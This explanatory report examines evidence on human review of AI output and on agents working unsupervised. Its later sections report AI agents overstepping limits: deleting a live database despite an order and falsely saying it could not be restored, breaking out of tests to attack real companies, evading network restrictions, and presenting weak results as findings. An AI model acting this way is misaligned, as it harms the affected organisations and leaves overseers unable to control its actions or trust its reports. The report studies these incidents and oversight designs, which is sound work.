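Sumner's team released the Rust version to the public on 20 August as part of *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), which also fixed more than 2,900 issues. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (Jarred, 2026) fixed at least seven faults that first appeared in 1.4. One stopped web requests too early if their time limit was four seconds or less, and another could cut off the end of a download. The release notes do not give the causes. Since 1.4 also added many features, some of these faults may be unrelated to the translation.

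The team has kept adding checks since it merged the code. Claude has carried out 11 rounds of security review, and a program called a fuzzer continuously feeds unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude writes but people review.

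## Whether human reviewers catch a model's errors

Human review makes a model's work safer only if the reviewer notices mistakes without adding too many new ones. In experiments and at work, reviewers often miss mistakes, especially when the model is better at the task than they are or they have already approved dozens of its outputs. They do much better when they know the subject well.

### People, AI and the two together

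*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the analysis that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, used 106 experiments to compare how well people and AI systems did alone and together. The experiments came out between 2020 and mid-2023, and most of the systems were not LLMs. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers analysed 420 papers on generative AI.

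Each difference in average performance was divided by the typical spread of the scores so that results in different units could be combined. A value of 0 means no difference, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

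People did better on average with AI than without it, but the better of the two working alone usually outperformed the pair. The second row of the 2026 results is less certain than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 measurements came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

The averages hide an important difference. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both (+0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows both patterns:

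| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 bird photographs, the AI alone made 27 errors and people working with it made 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, or 63%. For every 100 hotel reviews, people changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

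If that is right, review becomes less useful as models outperform the people who check them. But the results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. They also don't show whether a reviewer would stop a rare disaster, which may matter more than average accuracy.

### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources, such as medical reference sites. Graders, who did not know which doctors could use GPT-4, awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

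The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but in only three runs through the cases and with a prompt the researchers had refined. The model is now out of date, but the gap between its score and that of the doctors who used it still needs an explanation.

The doctors may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, stuck with their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. According to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not test any of these explanations. The doctors could use GPT-4 however they liked, and nobody asked them to check a finished answer. The trial therefore shows that giving doctors a good model is not enough to improve their diagnoses, but it is weaker evidence about formal review.

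Other trials found more benefit. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients' care, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. This fits the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which combinations of people and AI did better on tasks that involved creating something than on choices between fixed options.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that an LLM's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors identify rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model's answers were biased. The doctors who gained most from the model were therefore poorly equipped to make the diagnosis themselves when it was wrong.

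### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Researchers measure it by giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received wrong suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Their accuracy fell, though less among the more experienced radiologists.

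A larger simulation involved 223 health professionals. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that correct AI advice made them much more likely to reach the right decision, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

These effects can explain the pattern in the pooled experiments. Suppose a doctor is right in 70% of cases alone, 95% when an AI gives correct advice and 40% when its advice is wrong. If the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the results would be:

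| | Right when the AI is right (900 cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (100 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Doctor with AI | 855 | 40 | 895 |

With the AI's help, the doctor gets 895 cases right instead of 700. But of the 100 cases the AI gets wrong, the doctor now gets only 40 right, down from 70 without the AI. The doctor and the AI together also do slightly worse than the AI alone. A hospital that looked only at the doctor's overall improvement would not notice either problem.

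According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, automation bias is worse among trainees and non-specialists, who accept wrong advice more often, and when an AI's output is harder to check. A reviewer may need ten minutes to verify an answer that took the model ten seconds to produce. If the last fifty answers were right, skipping the check will usually seem like a sensible way to save time.

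Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise. A programmer who stops writing code, for example, may become worse at recognising bad code, so review could weaken over the years even if the model stayed the same. However, Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled results cannot show how working with AI affects people's skills in the long run.

### Members of the public

A patient who consults a chatbot at home is often the only person who could reject its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 British adults on ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they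 would normally use, such as an internet search.

The models did far better alone than with a participant, and the researchers could trace where the right answer got lost:

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 95% on average |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

Some participants left out important symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also had trouble choosing among the model's suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included one only about half the time.

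The group without an assigned chatbot was better at naming relevant conditions and about equally good at choosing what to do. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. When two participants described similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results are not a good reason to remove the person. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right course of action only 56% of the time. The patient is also the only source of information about the symptoms, so a system that decided alone would still need to ask better questions.

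### What written cases leave out

In most of these trials, participants read a written case, or vignette, in which someone has already picked out the relevant facts. In practice, a doctor has to question and examine the patient to find them. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against using GPT-4's high score to justify letting it diagnose patients without a doctor. A doctor might notice that a patient is confused or cannot afford a drug, but a model given only a summary cannot correct for what the summary omits.

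Vignettes may also make human reviewers look worse than they are. A participant with an hour to finish six cases can't order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week, as a doctor can in practice. Participants may also be less careful because no patient suffers if they are wrong.

Experiments could overstate how well people check a model's output in routine work. Researchers often plant many errors so that they can measure how people respond, whereas errors at work may be so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. People also tend to be more careful when they know someone is watching.

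When Bean and colleagues repeated their study with LLMs playing the patients, the simulated patients did better than the real ones, so the simulation overstated how well people do when they use the models. The models' scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how well people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people who used it got the corresponding scenario right.

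### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started work, which suggests that they read a plan more critically than a single command.

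Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a program approves or blocks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline approval fatigue. But fatigue explains only part of the problem, because the testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have read them.

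Combining the two checks would have stopped 943 of the commands, only six more than the 937 that auto mode blocked alone. This comparison favours auto mode in some ways. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. The experiment also included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones. Anthropic sells the product and has a commercial interest in longer sessions.

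Records of real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

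Many users had already given up on approving every action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, new users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. (A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

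Anthropic argues that a person needs to be able to intervene when it matters rather than approve every step. Experienced users' interruptions show that they are still paying some attention, but not how many errors they catch. About a third of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### When the amount of code doubles

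Reviewers can also have more work than they can handle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

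The company reached its target after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests. Their total number had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | About 19% | About 84% |
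| With a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

People still approved about half of all pull requests without comment. Because the number of pull requests had tripled, the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many without comment, but still wrote only about three reviews with comments a month. On these figures, roughly nine times as many changes as before went through without any human review.

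Code quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human review may not have been catching many serious faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. The faults may also take longer to appear, as with a security hole or code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues cannot distinguish these possibilities, because their measures leave out outages and undetected faults.

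The company is also an unusually favourable case, because it does not limit spending on AI tools and has many new programs. Its reviewers did scrutinise at least some of the AI-written code. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and attracted about 9% more comments.

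Studies of other projects also find both light and heavy review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Approval was faster and less thorough for developers with little responsibility for the code than for core members, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers focused on the riskiest changes. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Reviewers may examine some AI-written changes closely and leave many others unreviewed.

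### Invented legal citations

Many invented citations reach courts even though lawyers are personally responsible for what they file and can look up whether a case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, tracks them in his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI had invented, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

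The database had more than 1,200 cases by April 2026, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), and 2,184 by 10 October, according to the legal software vendor Vaquill (2026). These figures do not show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI, and the database leaves out both the errors that lawyers caught and those that nobody noticed. It also includes people who represented themselves.

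In May 2026, a judge in Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 after finding seven invented or misrepresented quotations in a filing. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a law clerk had already found invented quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct its own mistakes and filed the result without reading it.

Having more people sign a document does not necessarily help either. In Kansas, three lawyers signed briefs that a colleague had written with ChatGPT, and none of them checked the contents, according to Straight Arrow News' *Is it real or is it AI?*. Each may have assumed that somebody else had. Two federal judges also issued rulings that contained errors because nobody had verified an AI's output.

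Charlotin thinks the problem persists because AI is "just too good — but not perfect". A lawyer who finds twenty real citations in a row may stop checking before the invented one. Time pressure adds to the problem. The number of cases has risen despite larger penalties, including an order for a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. The fines may still deter some people, since more lawyers are using AI, which could itself increase the number of cases.

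### Replace the reviewer or repair the review

One response to this evidence is to replace human review. Emanuel wants AI to handle some patients alone, and Anthropic now usually has a program check its agents' actions. The case for replacing human review is fairly strong for individual commands, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught few of the dangerous ones and software can examine every action without getting tired. But Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

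Ben Green raised a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security, because an agency can justify using a faulty system by pointing to the person who checks it, then blame that person when it fails. He wants agencies to show in advance that the system is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval. His argument supports stricter control over whether to use a system at all, but does not support running the same system without a reviewer.

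The other response is to redesign the review. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, with mixed results:

- **Dividing the work.** Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis gave people and the AI separate parts of a task, much as Rajpurkar and Topol propose, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work went with better results, but they caution that other features of those experiments might be responsible.
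- **Changing how people and the model interact.** After Goh and colleagues' disappointing result, the researchers behind *From Tool to Teammate* built a version of GPT-4 to work through diagnoses with a doctor and tested it in a randomised trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* says that recent work suggests larger benefits from such arrangements and from training doctors to use AI. It also found signs of overreliance on its own system, which made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to the patient.
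- **Explaining the answer.** Explanations made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis, but they went with larger improvements in people's performance in the 2026 one. They can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The format may matter, since *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* attributes differences in doctors' performance to how GPT-4 presented its explanation.

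Other fixes are plausible but less well tested. A person could review an agent's plan instead of approving fifty commands, since users reject plans much more often than commands, though some of those rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than an error. Software could look up every legal citation and leave the lawyer to judge whether each case supports the argument. A model could refer only the cases it is unsure about to a person, but this depends on how well it recognises them. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for how thoroughly people review code and decide in advance which changes can skip human review.

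An organisation can test its reviewers with planted errors, as Anthropic did, whatever review design it chooses. It also needs to count how often reviewers change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model is 99% accurate and reviewers catch only 5% of its errors, about the rate for Anthropic's testers late in a session. The reviewers would make the results worse if they changed more than about one in 2,000 right answers to wrong ones.

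## What has happened when models worked with little review

Reviewers' mistakes justify removing review only if the work stays good enough without it. Researchers have tested whether it does by giving agents whole jobs and grading the results, and companies have tried going without review with their own customers and systems.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent can complete a freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Most came from freelancers, who sold the researchers their finished work along with the client's brief and files. An agent gets the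 same brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. A client would notice many of these faults immediately, but only after the agent had delivered the work.

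OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more favourable picture. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which, although the model's style may sometimes have given it away. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied.

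| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Tasks that professionals wrote for the test |
| Typical output | Images, 3D models, video, audio | Reports, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time for a professional | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score at launch | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5's score | 6.3% | 84.9% |
| Best recent score | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |

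GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on more than four fifths of one set of tasks but failed more than nine tenths of another. These recent scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

The kind of work probably explains most of this gap. Models are better at text than at images and sound, and they are poor at operating the programs needed to inspect a 3D model or a video. The length of the work seems to matter less. On GDPval, success fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index it was flat or rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety notes that models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, are therefore a poor guide to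 this kind of work.

GDPval also makes the work easier by supplying everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Good formatting may also raise scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when GDPval launched, lagged far behind people on plain text, but that over 80% of the deliverables were PDFs, spreadsheets and other files.

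Early results on the Remote Labor Index probably understated what models could do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents originally had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises their work. Some of the rise in scores from 2.5% to 15.8% may therefore come from the better set-up. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, even with much more time and software than the first agents had.

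Neither test includes a client who changes their mind, a colleague who has to agree, or a company policy buried in an old email. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if models score highly, people will delegate more tasks and spend more of their time checking the results. They don't take high scores to mean that a model could take over a whole job.

### What a high score means without a reviewer

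An organisation that stops reviewing a model's work needs to know how bad the model's failures are as well as how common. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to rate GPT-5 work that had been judged worse than a professional's. The experts rated about 3% of it catastrophic (for example, a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer) and about 26% unusable. Most of the rest was acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and in 23% of the ratings the expert preferred GPT-5's version.

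GPT-5.5 loses about 151 out of every 1,000 comparisons. If its losses were as severe as GPT-5's, four or five of the losing pieces of work would be catastrophic and about 39 more would be unusable. This is a rough estimate, because a better model may also make milder mistakes.

Patwardhan and colleagues also measured what it costs to keep the reviewer. A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the professional. But if a professional reviewed each attempt and redid the ones that were not good enough, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Even a model that never failed would make it only about 3.6 times as fast as long as the review took 109 minutes, which gives companies a strong incentive to shorten or skip the review. (The comparison leaves out the time that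 managers spend reviewing human work.)

Having a model do the review would save people time, but the Center for AI Safety found that its automatic judge approved far too many projects. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate on older models' work matched that of human judges. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. So people would have rejected at least 65% of the projects it approved.

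In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. A reviewer has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, which the automatic judge could not do reliably.

Newer models still fail to complete much professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* gives agents 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries, with results that software can verify. The best agent, running Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, so the three were within four tasks of each other.

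### Two research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that had no set answer to grade against. They recruited two teams that had submitted unpublished papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent the central question of each paper. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Each team then graded the agent's paper on its question as if reviewing it for the conference.

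The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clearly rejected, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like those of the human researchers. They then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They also spent less than half of their budget and ignored explicit limits on paper length.

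The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the problems that the human experts later found, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Software that detects a fault therefore helps little if the agent cannot work out how to fix it.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, had already argued that AI's reliability lags behind its capability. But when the team repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

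In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. But in OpenAI's records of its own research, more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

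### Phone calls, shopping and customer service

Some products that look autonomous rely on people. In *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Shivam cites a Reuters report that Meta is testing a "human concierge" for Muse, its personal agent. Muse phones businesses to book appointments or ask for quotes. In the test, which covers half of Meta's employees, Muse can pass a request to a contractor, who makes the call instead.

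The human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time, according to an internal post. The AI alone succeeded less often, but the report does not give its rate. More accurate models would not prevent some of these failures, because one insurance company repeatedly hung up when it recognised an automated caller. Meta says it is working with businesses to improve the feature.

Google relied partly on human callers for Duplex, a system that booked restaurant tables by phone. In 2019, it said that people started about a quarter of the calls, and that 15% of the calls the AI started needed human help. The AI therefore handled roughly 64% of all calls by itself, even though Google had limited it to a few narrow tasks.

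The shopping agent that Perplexity launched in 2024 also had human checkers. When TechCrunch asked it to buy toothpaste, one order failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and another took eight hours. Perplexity did not disclose how often people stepped in, so outsiders could not tell how reliable the agent was without them.

Having people back up a model has its own risks. Meta employees warned that contractors could accidentally see sensitive information, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist remark during a call.

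A customer-service example was more successful, although the company later partly reversed course. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. It reported that customers were about as satisfied as they were with human staff and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. In 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the AI assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

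Klarna's early figures could be accurate even though the company later changed course. An average satisfaction score can stay level while a minority of customers with complicated problems get much worse service. Klarna also reported the figures itself, and they measured satisfaction rather than whether the answers were correct.

Some of the best evidence of success with light review comes from coding. The company that He and colleagues studied did not have to undo a noticeably larger share of its changes after human review declined, and the closely supervised translation of Bun introduced few known faults for its size. Both had extensive automatic checks, and software teams can usually reverse a bad change. A company that uses an agent to answer customers or pay invoices may lack both advantages.

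### Deleted databases

In most of the failures described so far, an agent attempts the job it was given and does it badly. In other cases, an agent does something nobody authorised.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies. Lemkin was working with the agent at the time, but nothing forced it to wait for his approval before it ran the command. The agent also told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit apologised and said it would separate test databases from live ones.

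In April 2026, an agent deleted a database at PocketOS, a software company. Reading an agent's code more closely would not prevent such incidents if the harmful step is a single command that takes effect immediately.

### Agents that broke into other companies

The most serious known cases of 2026 happened at AI laboratories. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were authorised to attack only targets inside the test and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

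Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents in time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report and Fortune's coverage. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had configured the tests incorrectly, so people were at least partly to blame. The company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.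 In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

In another case at OpenAI, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. The harm seems to have been small compared with the July attack, but an agent had again gone beyond what OpenAI allowed.

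Developers had told many of these agents to look for ways into computer systems, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent that processes refunds would attack another company. They are stronger evidence that an agent may leave a test environment even when its developers intended it to stay there.

### Whether newer models stay within limits

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI created a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible hacking task and checks whether the model attacks anything outside the permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the newer Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products.

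On OpenAI's internal safety test for ordinary computer use, where lower scores are better, Sol scored 22.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 9.5% and Astra 2.4%. Adding a program that reviews each action made a much larger difference for Sol, whose score fell to 4.3%, than for Astra, whose score fell to 1.8%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result. In its simulation, an early version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attack, though OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The two tests used different tasks, so both results may be correct, but a perfect score on OpenAI's test does not mean that Astra always respects limits.

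OpenAI also acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which could make the remaining cases harder to catch. Reuters reports that OpenAI has since shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### What incident reports leave out

A list of incidents is not enough to estimate how likely an agent is to cause one, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. Suppose agents delete ten live databases in a year. If companies ran 100,000 comparable sessions that year, the risk was one in 10,000 per session, and a company running 50 a day could expect to lose a database about every seven months. If companies ran a billion sessions, the risk was one in 100 million.

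The number of incidents is also uncertain. A deleted database is obvious, and its owner may complain in public. But if an agent records a payment under the wrong customer, the error may go unnoticed for years, and a company that does notice has little reason to announce it. Reports therefore probably understate the total number of failures and overstate the share that are dramatic.

People also delete databases and break rules, and incident reports don't show whether agents do so more often. To find out, a company would need to record how often agents and people do these things in the same kind of work and with the same permissions.

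Incident reports are much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. One deletion is enough to prove that an agent had a permission it did not need, and an organisation can remove that permission without waiting for better statistics.

### What companies allow

Companies may be growing more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of organisations that use autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. In August, 56% said this.

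That figure includes plans as well as current practice. In August, 32% already allowed such changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building systems to allow them. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations that use autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the results may not represent companies in general. Different people answered the July survey.

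A change in who answered could explain some of the fall, but the growing share of people with the final say on buying AI, from 44% of respondents in July to 53% in August, does not. These buyers were more willing than average to allow unreviewed changes in both months, so their larger share should have raised the August figure. Among them alone, the figure fell from 88% to 61%.

Plumb says that the survey cannot explain the change. The attack on Hugging Face became public in July and may have worried some respondents. Others may have had problems of their own. Of the respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one system had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customners noticed. A single failure among hundreds of successful releases would count, so the figure is not the share of systems that failed.

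Companies are still using automatic checks. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% between the two surveys. When asked which area of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% of August respondents chose human review, 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems and 21% chose automated testing.

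## How low an error rate has to be, and who decides

How low a model's error rate must be before human review is unnecessary depends on how much harm an error does, who suffers it and how good the reviewer is. Two people who agree that a model is wrong in 1% of cases may still disagree about whether a person should check its work, because one is thinking of refunds and the other of prescriptions.

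### When review is worth its cost

On average, reviewing an output pays if:

cost of review < error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss per error

Suppose a model makes mistakes in 1% of cases and a reviewer catches 70% of them. If a mistake costs $500, review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.7 × $500 = $3.50 per case, so an organisation should pay no more than that for it. At $60 an hour, that buys three and a half minutes of a reviewer's time. If a mistake costs $50,000, review is worth up to $350 per case, which buys nearly six hours.

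The same rule gives the error rate below which review stops paying. For a $10 review that catches 70% of errors, the results are:

| Loss per error | Review stops paying below |
|---|---|
| $500 | 1 error in 35 cases |
| $5,000 | 1 in 350 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 3,500 |
| $5 million | 1 in 350,000 |

If a model's error rate fell from one in 100 cases to one in 1,000, an organisation could stop reviewing work where an error costs $5,000, but not work where an error costs $50,000.

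The reviewer's catch rate matters as much as the model's error rate. If the reviewer caught only 5% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the $350 would fall to $25. Reviewers who change right answers to wrong ones reduce the value of review further.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses averages, which suit small and frequent losses. It treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $100, but a small company might not survive losing $1 million. No payment can undo a death, and people will disagree about what price to put on one. An organisation can therefore reasonably keep a person in charge of irreversible actions even when review costs too much under the rule.

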